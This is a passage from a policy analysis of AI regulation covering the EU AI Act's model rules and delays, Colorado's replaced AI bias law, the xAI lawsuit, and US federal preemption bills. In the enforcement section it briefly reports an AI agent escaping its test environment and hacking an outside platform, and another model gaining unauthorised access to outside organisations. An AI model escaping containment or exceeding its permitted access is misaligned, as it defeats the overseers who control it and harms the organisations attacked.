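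The governments' argument works best where the person using a model can control the risk. An employer can check whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, whoever built the underlying model. The argument works badly for deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon will not comply with rules on high-risk uses, so the developer is the only party a regulator can hold responsible beforehand. Most foundation models in 2023 were too weak for this to matter, which is a good reason to put heavier duties on the few that were powerful enough, but the governments' paper rejected that solution.

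### The December package

The Commission offered a compromise on November 19. It kept the two tiers but weakened the duties, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and adopted the governments' idea of model cards. The draft would initially measure systemic risk by computing power, provided for non-binding codes of practice, and did not mention sanctions. Within two days it had become the basis for negotiation.

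The rules on models were one of three main disputes. The others were over police use of facial recognition and similar tools, where governments wanted more exceptions to the limits, and over how to divide enforcement between the EU and national authorities. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's side, told IAPP that the three disputes were "interlinked" and negotiators had to solve them in parallel. In a package like this, a negotiator may accept a weaker clause on models to get a stronger one on policing. Members of Parliament who supported one part of the bargain but opposed another could no longer vote on them separately.

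Negotiators had little time, because Spain's presidency ended in December and European elections were due in June 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, had said in mid-November that negotiators might leave the model rules out of the text and let a future EU body settle them, though Parliament did not want this.

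The last round began on December 6. By early the next morning, negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI, according to IAPP, and the police provisions then held up the talks. The institutions announced a deal late on December 8. Outsiders cannot tell what either side conceded in exchange for the model rules, because the sessions were closed and the terms stayed provisional until the rest was agreed. The governments' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously in February 2024, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. France, Germany and Italy accepted a law containing binding rules they had opposed, so their campaign is better described as an attempt to weaken the Act than to wreck it.

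The table compares Parliament's text and the governments' paper with the law. The last column draws on the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 53*, and the fines come from *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | AI Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every foundation model | Every foundation model, with no separate tier | Every general-purpose model, with an upper tier for "systemic risk" |
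| Duties for all models | Reduce foreseeable risks; examine training data; test; document; register | Provide a model card | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable | None | None | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |
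| Open-source models | Same duties | No exemption | Exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Role of a code | None; developers take account of technical standards | Replaces statutory duties | One way for developers to show that they comply |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The law most resembles Spain's tiered draft of November 5, with the Commission's vocabulary and codes of practice added. The duties for ordinary models are close to the model cards that the three governments wanted, plus the copyright rules. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce risks, as Parliament wanted. The governments lost on the two tiers, on binding duties and on fines. They had little to do with the end of Parliament's universal duties, which Parliament had dropped three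 weeks before their paper. But the auditing duties in Spain's draft disappeared, as audits did from the California and New York bills.

The EU's fines are far heavier than the American ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue risks up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales, compared with ten minutes of sales under California's law. A closed negotiation against three of the EU's largest governments produced a tougher penalty than either state's public process. One reason is that the three governments wanted an AI Act, so they could not credibly claim to prefer having no law.

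The boundary between the tiers is unusually easy to move. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it must update the thresholds as technology changes, through delegated acts that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. When negotiators made the deal, the threshold was thought to cover only GPT-4 and perhaps one Google model. By May 2026, it covered about 18 models, according to CSIS. The Commission now says the threshold is under review. Raising it could free many developers from the heavier duties without reopening the Act.

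### Escaping the high-risk list

The negotiators also weakened the Act's rules on uses by changing a definition. The Act lists sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI systems for listed purposes in those areas have to meet strict requirements on testing, data and human oversight. Under the Commission's original proposal, every listed system counted as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm. The article treats this as true if the system meets any one of four conditions:

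- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This includes a program that scores job applicants, but one that converts CVs into a standard format could avoid the classification.

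There is a good case for the exemption, because without it a spell-checker for court clerks might need the same paperwork as software that recommends sentences. But "preparatory" is a broad term. A summary of an asylum seeker's file is preparatory, even though a busy official may read nothing else before deciding.

The developer also judges whether its own system is exempt. A company that believes its system is exempt has to document its reasons, register the system and hand over the documents if an authority asks. Parliament's June text would also have let companies claim an exemption, but they would have had to notify the authority, which would have had three months to object. Under the final text, the authority has to find mistaken claims itself. The exemption doesn't change the wording of any requirement for high-risk systems, but some systems no longer have to meet any of them.

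Registration makes such a search practical. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping it for exempt systems. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept registration in a simpler form and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, so they do not apply yet.

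### Who wrote the words?

Critics blamed the companies for the governments' position. Taylor Wessing wrote that Germany, France and Italy had made a U-turn under pressure from national AI firms. Mistral had unusually good access in Paris because one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. The governments were open about the interest they were defending, and their paper said the rules should let "European players" emerge. Access and motive do not show that the companies changed the governments' minds, because a government may want a national AI industry without being lobbied.

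Comparing documents gives more direct evidence. In October, the German and French digital industry associations, Bitkom and Numeum (2023), sent negotiators a joint letter asking for an "innovation-friendly legal framework" that reflected "European values". The governments used almost the same words in the title of their paper a month later. In September, a German industry paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), had asked legislators to regulate "the uses of the technology" in a measured way. A joint statement from 15 trade associations, led by the technology lobby group CCIA Europe, urged negotiators to focus regulation on high-risk applications "and not on the underlying technology as such". The governments wrote that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such".

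Phrases like these are weak evidence of copying. "Innovation-friendly" and "European values" are common in Brussels, and the idea of regulating by risk came from the Commission's own proposal. The wording of the last pair is closer, but that does not show who borrowed from whom, or whether both borrowed from a third document.

In the best-known study of this kind, a 2013 project called LobbyPlag compared lobbying papers with amendments to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It found that members of Parliament had proposed passages copied word for word from companies and business groups, including Amazon and eBay. Matching whole sentences is strong evidence that text was copied from one document to another. LobbyPlag could link the copied text to individual members because amendments in Parliament carry their proposers' names, whereas nobody signs individual sentences in a trilogue compromise.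 But the matches were in proposals, many of which failed, and the final GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A member may also copy a lobbyist's wording because the member already agreed with it.

A match between a company's request and the law can also be misleading evidence of influence. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, called for research and open-source exemptions in October 2023, and the Act contains both. But Parliament and the Council had each already included a research exemption in their positions, so the request cannot explain that exemption. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that Time published in 2023. Parliament later gave foundation models their own rules and did not treat them all as high-risk. Researchers and other companies had made similar arguments, so OpenAI may have helped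 to change the outcome or merely agreed with it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimates that technology companies spend more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, according to Verfassungsblog. The group also found that three-quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for a public body. It has an interest in alarming figures, but its spending total comes from companies' own entries in the EU's lobbying register. These numbers are good evidence of unequal access but not of which clause changed as a result, and in this case the heaviest spenders still ended up with binding duties.

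The most useful evidence would be dated documents showing a government's position before and after a company's request, with a distinctive detail from the request appearing in the later document. Trilogue drafts sometimes leak, but records of conversations between ministers and company executives seldom do. Comparing drafts therefore misses the clauses that somebody persuaded negotiators not to write.

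### The rules in force

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from hundreds of companies and other groups. The Act thus settled the main duties and left much of the detail until later, a milder version of the idea Benifei had mentioned. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code, though Meta refused. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed in 2025, although their governments had argued against statutory duties partly for their sake.

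The code remains voluntary. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve it through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect". A developer that ignores the code still has to prove another way that it meets the statutory duties, which is the main difference from what the three governments proposed.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office's capacity is limited. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI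 Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The 2026 regulation asks the Commission to provide adequate staff, but only in a recital, a part of the law that explains its reasons and is not legally binding.

The first serious case concerns incidents during testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.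 In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies.

Lawyers whom Constantin cites doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the developer's heaviest duties may not cover the period in which these incidents happened. Parliament's 2023 text would have required developers to show, before release, that they had dealt with risks "prior and throughout development", but that requirement would not have covered a model that a company never released. Despite what its sponsors lost, New York's replacement RAISE Act will require large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally.

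## Postponing a law before it takes effect: Colorado and the EU

Most laws start to apply months or years after they pass, and opponents can use the gap to ask the legislature to postpone the start date without changing any of the law's duties. The extra time lets them challenge the law in court, lobby for changes or get it replaced. If they succeed before the law applies, no company ever has to comply with the original version.

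Opponents of a bill win if the legislature does nothing, but once the bill is enacted they need a majority to stop it from taking effect. They will probably find a majority for a delay more easily than for a repeal. A legislator who voted for the law can vote to postpone it without admitting a mistake, and a sponsor may accept a later date to avoid losing the law altogether.

Some postponements are honest. Suppose a law requires developers to hire a state-approved auditor from January, and by December the state has approved none. Every developer would break the law on the day it took effect, even those willing to comply. Like anyone with a genuine objection to a bill, someone making an honest request for delay says what is missing and drops the request once it is supplied.

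In practice the two are hard to separate, because expecting a delay can make people unready. A company that expects the date to move has little reason to spend money on compliance, and can later say truthfully that it needs more time. Officials who expect the legislature to rewrite a law have little reason to write rules under it.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's SB 24-205 is the clearest American example of this tactic in AI law, although it concerned discrimination in automated decisions rather than catastrophic risk. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers to document the risk of discrimination and tell the attorney general if they discovered a significant risk. It required businesses that used the systems, known as deployers, to manage the risk, review their systems every year, tell people when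 AI was making a decision about them and let them appeal. The House passed the bill by 41 to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, warning legislators in a letter that its "complex compliance regime" could hold back innovation. The act would not take effect until February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that Polis wanted industry and others to use the interval to "fine tune the provisions". Unlike Hochul, who signed New York's RAISE Act after legislators had agreed to replace its text, Polis had no agreement on changes when he signed, but he had 21 months to get one.

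The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had not expected Colorado to act alone. He and a Connecticut senator had worked on identical bills, but as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version. Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead. Rodriguez refused, arguing that the attorney general could take advice while writing the rules. Polis's administration worried that the bill was too strict, whereas the attorney general's office had testified that its safeguards might be too weak.

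Legislators tried to amend the act in their regular session of 2025 but could not agree. In a special session later that year, they managed only to move the starting date to June 30, 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Colorado's legislature meets from January to May, so the five-month delay gave legislators the whole 2026 session to work on a rewrite. Under the original date, the act would have applied a few weeks into that session, before they could easily finish one.

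In the autumn of 2025 a working group of legislators, officials and other interested parties started developing a new framework. It published a proposal on March 17, 2026, which its members said needed more work. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the group as a task force that the governor convened. The group supplied many of the ideas for replacing the law, though Rodriguez had rejected a task force as a substitute for the law in 2024.

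### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Two weeks later the US government asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional "disparate impact", as when a hiring tool rejects women more often than men although nobody designed it to. It also objected to the act's exemption for some forms of discrimination meant to promote diversity.

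Attorney General Phil Weiser did not oppose a pause. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the joint motion of April 24, in which Weiser's office said it would write no rules until the legislative session ended and would not enforce the act until the rules were finished. This was reasonable, since legislators were about to change the law. It also left a law due to take effect in ten weeks without rules or anyone to enforce it.

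A magistrate judge granted the motion on April 27 without ruling on whether the act was constitutional. xAI plans to request a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or pursuing any violation that happens up to 14 days after the judge decides that request. This is broader than an ordinary pause, because the state cannot later penalise violations from that period. The order also appears to protect every company, since it does not refer only to xAI's violations.

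The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and legislators passed one. xAI has until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to ask for its injunction. If the attorney general adopts them on January 1, 2027, the last day the new law allows, xAI can file as late as January 29. The protected period then lasts until two weeks after the judge's decision, however long that takes. Unless the court changes its order or the case ends, nobody will be able to enforce the new law when it takes effect.

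The lawsuit probably did not cause the rewrite, because the working group's proposal came out three weeks before xAI sued and Polis had wanted changes for two years. But the lawsuit may have influenced the details. Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the replacement left out the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

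xAI did much worse in Minnesota, where the state defended its law. That law bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, and it took effect on August 1, 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. The court refused because xAI had waited so long, and in September it refused a preliminary injunction mainly for the same reason. xAI has appealed. In Colorado the company had waited almost two years and lost nothing by it. Minnesota's shorter gap may have helped, but a ban on fake nudes is also much easier for a state to defend than a duty to prevent unintended bias.

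### What the replacement removed

Legislators published the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The House passed it on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, 47 days before the 2024 act was due to start. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 act would never take effect.

The table compares the two, using the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the Consumer Finance Monitor's comparison and a list of removed provisions in EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC is a privacy group that backs strong state AI laws.

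| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about people | Tools that process personal data and "materially influence" such decisions |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers | No such duty, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Checks by deployers | Risk-management programme, impact assessments, annual reviews | None, but deployers must keep records for three years |
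| Reports to the attorney general | Required when a developer found a significant risk of discrimination | None |
| Notice to the public | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Chance to correct data and appeal | Explanation within 30 days; chance to correct data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

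Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The 2024 act would have required the employer to assess the tool for this kind of problem, and both the employer and the developer to take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the new law, each rejected woman can learn that a tool played a part, correct false facts in her file, though not the score itself, and ask for a person to review the decision. The new law doesn't require anyone to compare the results for men and women, and a single applicant cannot see a pattern across thousands of decisions. She could still sue for discrimination, but the new law does little to help her discover that she has a case.

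Accounts of the new law's exemptions conflict. The Consumer Finance Monitor, which writes for lenders, says the law ended exemptions for federally regulated firms, bringing in many more companies. EPIC says many industries remain exempt. The text partly supports both. Lenders are now covered, though a suitable federal credit notice can satisfy the disclosure rules. Most health-care organisations are exempt except when they make employment decisions, and insurers that already follow a separate state law on algorithms count as complying. The bill also gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need less than half of one extra full-time employee.

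Rodriguez, who wrote the original law, also sponsored its replacement and told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors say the new version balances consumer protection against the burden on business. They can also argue that people turned down by an algorithm will get some rights from a law that businesses are less likely to fight. But the duty of care was the part that required companies to prevent discrimination, and the sponsor had said in 2024 that discrimination was "the core of this bill". By that measure, the replacement changed the law's purpose.

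Businesses have already asked for another delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general to leave at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The draft rules keep the date of January 1, 2027, and the department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber's request for more time is reasonable because legislators set the same deadline for finishing the rules as for starting the duties, so companies may see the final rules only days before they apply. But companies have known the main duties since May, and the Chamber wants narrower rules as well as more time.

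### Europe's missing standards

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in the same summer, and its reasons were easier to check. The Act's high-risk duties apply to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. These duties are stated in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, but the Act does not specify what tests would show this.

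Technical standards are meant to fill that gap. European standards bodies turn each general duty into procedures engineers can follow, and regulators presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the matching part of the law. Without the standards, a company must devise its own tests and hope that a regulator will accept them. Large firms can pay lawyers and engineers for this work, but small ones would struggle.

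The standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the duties and the arrangements for certifying systems that need an outside check. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the official reasons for the 2026 regulation, cites these delays as the ground for moving the dates. Member governments share the blame, since they were slow to set up the authorities and then, in the Council, approved a postponement partly because the authorities did not exist. But the companies could not have fixed these delays, so the postponement passes the first test of honesty.

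In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start only after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in products. This made sense because the original date had failed after legislators guessed how long the standards would take, and a second guess might fail too.

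Tying the duties to the standards could also have rewarded regulated companies for slow work on European standards, which industry experts help write. Nobody could have planned for a date that depended on a future Commission decision. The proposal limited these problems by setting final dates of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, after which the duties would apply in any case.

Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation's recitals cite legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays as reasons for having the standards ready in time. The legislators set the duties to start on the latest dates the Commission's plan had allowed, which gave certainty but ruled out an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner.

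| Provision | Original date | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | August 2, 2026 | Six months after a decision that standards are ready; December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after that decision; August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
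| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes of real people without consent and for child abuse material | None | None | December 2, 2026 |

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rules for products held it up. The regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied without the standards in place. Until that last week, any company that had stopped preparing because it expected a delay was taking a risk.

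The postponement left most of the Act alone, including the rules for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's page on the changes, is nearly right to say that nothing already in force was rolled back. The exception is the requirement that companies ensure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and staff don't have to reach any particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies completely, but Parliament insisted on keeping this milder form.

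The Council and Parliament also made the Act stricter by adding the two bans in the table, which the Commission had not proposed. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026. The legislators would probably not have added prohibitions if they had only wanted to use the delay to dismantle the Act.

### A temporary delay with permanent effects

Moving the European dates gave companies more time to comply and also more time to qualify for the Act's grace period, which covers systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

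A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first sale under the original date. Under the new date, the tool can stay on sale without meeting them, while a rival that launches a similar tool a month later must comply in full. Each month of postponement therefore adds systems that may escape the duties for years. AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption through redesign, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning them.

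The regulation also made an exception for machinery. It moved AI in machines out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. Those duties now depend on the Commission finishing another set of rules on time, and the same kind of dependence caused the original delay.

### Does delay lead to repeal?

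Colorado fits the claim that a postponed law will never take effect, but the EU so far does not. Colorado's legislators delayed the act once and replaced it before the new date. The EU's duties remain law, with later dates and mostly the same content. The length of the delay does not explain the difference, because Colorado's was five months and the EU's first is 16.

The reasons for the delays explain the difference better. Colorado's legislators postponed their act because they disagreed about what it should require, and the governor had objected to it from the day he signed it. The delay gave the act's critics another session to try to change it. European legislators mostly agreed on the duties in their law but postponed it because the tools for complying were missing. They also changed the text in the same regulation that moved the dates, so the law's content did not stay open during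 the delay.

Two cases cannot show how often delay ends in repeal. Outside AI, some postponed laws have been repealed and others have taken effect. The US health reform of 2010 included a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice, to 2020 and then 2022, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. In 2020, during the pandemic, the EU postponed its new medical device rules by a year. They took effect in 2021, although legislators later gave makers of older devices several more years to comply.

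The European case is also unfinished, because the first high-risk duties do not apply for another year and the same legislators could postpone them again. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and companies still ask for more time, it will be harder to believe that the delay was only about standards.

Among the frontier-AI laws, the Illinois audit duty is the most exposed to this tactic. It does not start until 2028, so the companies that will have to pay for the audits have all of 2027 to ask legislators to postpone or remove it.

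## Preemption as a poison pill in US federal AI bills

Congress could also stop the Illinois audit requirement before it starts by passing a federal AI law that overrides state ones. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to attach a ban on state AI rules to a budget bill, a defence bill and two versions of a federal safety law. Most safety groups want federal safety rules without the ban, and many of the ban's supporters have little interest in those rules. Combining the two may be the only way to pass either, or it may cause both to fail.

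### When a trade becomes a poison pill

The case against joining them has three steps:

1. A federal safety rule for frontier AI has enough support to pass.
2. A ban on state AI rules does not have enough support to pass by itself.
3. Some people who want the federal rule would rather have no federal law than accept the ban with it, and the rule cannot pass without them.

If all three are true, adding the ban defeats the rule. Supporters of preemption dispute the first, arguing that Republicans have no reason to accept new duties on AI companies unless the companies get a single set of national rules in return. If they are right, the rule could pass only with the ban attached.

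Suppose a federal AI safety rule needs 60 votes in the Senate, and someone proposes adding a ban on state AI laws. Forty senators want the rule but would rather have nothing than the rule with the ban. Another 20 would vote for the rule with or without the ban, and the remaining 40 would vote against any safety rule. The rule alone passes with 60 votes, but with the ban it gets only 20. Now suppose instead that the middle 20 will vote for the rule only if it includes the ban, and the last 40 will accept the rule to get the ban. The rule alone gets 40 votes, and the package passes with 60. The ban is a poison pill in the first case, but in the second the rule can't pass without it. The 40 safety advocates say they oppose the ban in both cases, so their opposition doesn't show whether it is a poison pill.

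The same reply applies to the ban's supporters, who also need votes from the other side. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state AI laws will require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung works at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, so this is a concession from the ban's own side.

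Having no federal law is less bad for safety groups than it was in 2024, because California, New York and Illinois now have frontier-AI laws. Each new state law makes these groups less willing to accept a federal ban on state AI laws, and makes such a ban more valuable to AI companies.

Whether it is fair to trade state laws for a federal rule depends mostly on how closely the ban on state laws matches that rule. If the federal rule is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, and the ban covers the same subjects, safety advocates lose little except the chance to win stronger state laws later. If the ban covers more subjects than the rule or takes effect sooner, they give up state protections and get nothing in return.

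### The 2025 moratorium

The first attempt at preemption offered no federal rule. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Congress has often replaced state rules with national ones, as it did for trucking in 1994, but has almost never banned state rules without replacing them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the idea in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". In May the House passed, by one vote, a large Republican budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

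The ban's supporters put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, instead of the usual 60 votes, under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule requires everything in such a bill to have a real effect on the budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. A ban on state regulation has no obvious budgetary effect, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made $500 million in new broadband grants conditional on a state's compliance with the ban.

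The parliamentarian accepted this, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, but reopened the question a few days later. The worry was that the wording might let the Commerce Department also withhold money from an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme, even from states that took none of the new grants. The revised text put a state's share of that programme at risk only if the state accepted some of the $500 million in new grants.

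On paper, states could then refuse the money and keep their laws, but the offer would have tempted some much more than others. Montana's allocation from the broadband programme equals 22% of its state budget, and New York's equals 0.3%. In many states the governor alone could have accepted the money, and the ban would have bound later governors too.

Supporters of the ban said companies could not cope with a patchwork of conflicting state laws. Obsolete found little evidence of real conflict, where one state requires what another forbids. When it asked for examples, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a leading supporter, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. Such differences still cost companies money because lawyers have to check each law, but a company can usually comply with all the laws by following the strictest.

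Members of both parties opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general warned that it would cancel laws against deepfakes and automated phone scams. Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general opposed it, as did over 140 civil society groups. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it came back to the House with the ban in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote in May, so her vote alone could have defeated it.

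### An exemption that cancels itself

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Nashville's musicians. Just before the final votes, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and rights to a person's name, image and voice.

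The exemption covered only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, whose summary Obsolete reprinted, concluded that the compromise did not seem to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt.

Suppose a state requires companies that run image generators to block sexual pictures of real people. The law is on the exempt list, but to obey it a company must build filters, test them and sometimes refuse harmless requests. The company can argue that this burden is undue. If a court agrees, the law loses its exemption and the five-year ban applies. The laws most likely to work would be the easiest to challenge, because they tend to place more of a burden on companies. A state that expected to win might still hesitate to enforce its law if that meant years in court with its broadband money at risk.

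Blackburn withdrew from the compromise within a day or so. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, and Cruz was among the 99. Far fewer than 99 senators opposed preemption. Before the deal, Obsolete calculated that Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove the ban, and reported that three Republicans had signed a letter against it and two more had voiced concerns. Once those votes made the outcome clear, the ban's remaining supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it.

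### The defence bill and the executive order

The ban's supporters tried again that autumn. In November 2025, as Jung recounts, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Republican leaders considered adding a ban to the defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members find it hard to vote against such a bill over one provision, so it attracts proposals that could not pass alone.

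In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress opposed any attempt to put a moratorium in the defence bill and objected to an executive order the White House was planning. The bill passed in December without a moratorium. Its AI provisions dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

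Trump signed the order that month. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, it instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as the department later did in Colorado, and threatened states' federal funding. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Sen. Murphy's office, describes a Democratic bill to block the order so that states would not lose money for passing AI safeguards. Five months before the order, the Senate had rejected much the same threat to state funding by 99 votes to 1.

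Supporters of preemption also offered to pair it with online safety bills for children, which are popular in both parties. But Tech Policy Press reported that members of a House subcommittee split along party lines in December 2025 over whether the broader child safety bills should themselves override state law. A child safety law would also do nothing for people who fear AI-assisted biological weapons and would lose California's frontier-AI law under preemption.

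### The Great American AI Act

In 2026 the ban's supporters finally offered a federal safety rule in exchange. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials who had previously dismissed such risks. On June 4 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties".

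The draft's safety rules went further than California's or New York's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes safety frameworks like those in SB 53, fines of up to $1 million a day and protection for whistleblowers, including contractors. Every large frontier developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

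In return, for three years the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate the use of AI models, apply general laws, and let injured people sue under ordinary liability law. The schedule was generous to the safety side, because states would get their powers back after three years while the federal duties would remain.

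However, the draft would have preempted more state laws than it replaced with federal duties. Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with similar federal duties. The office listed other laws that the draft would preempt without a federal equivalent, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction and displaced all of these laws in one clause.

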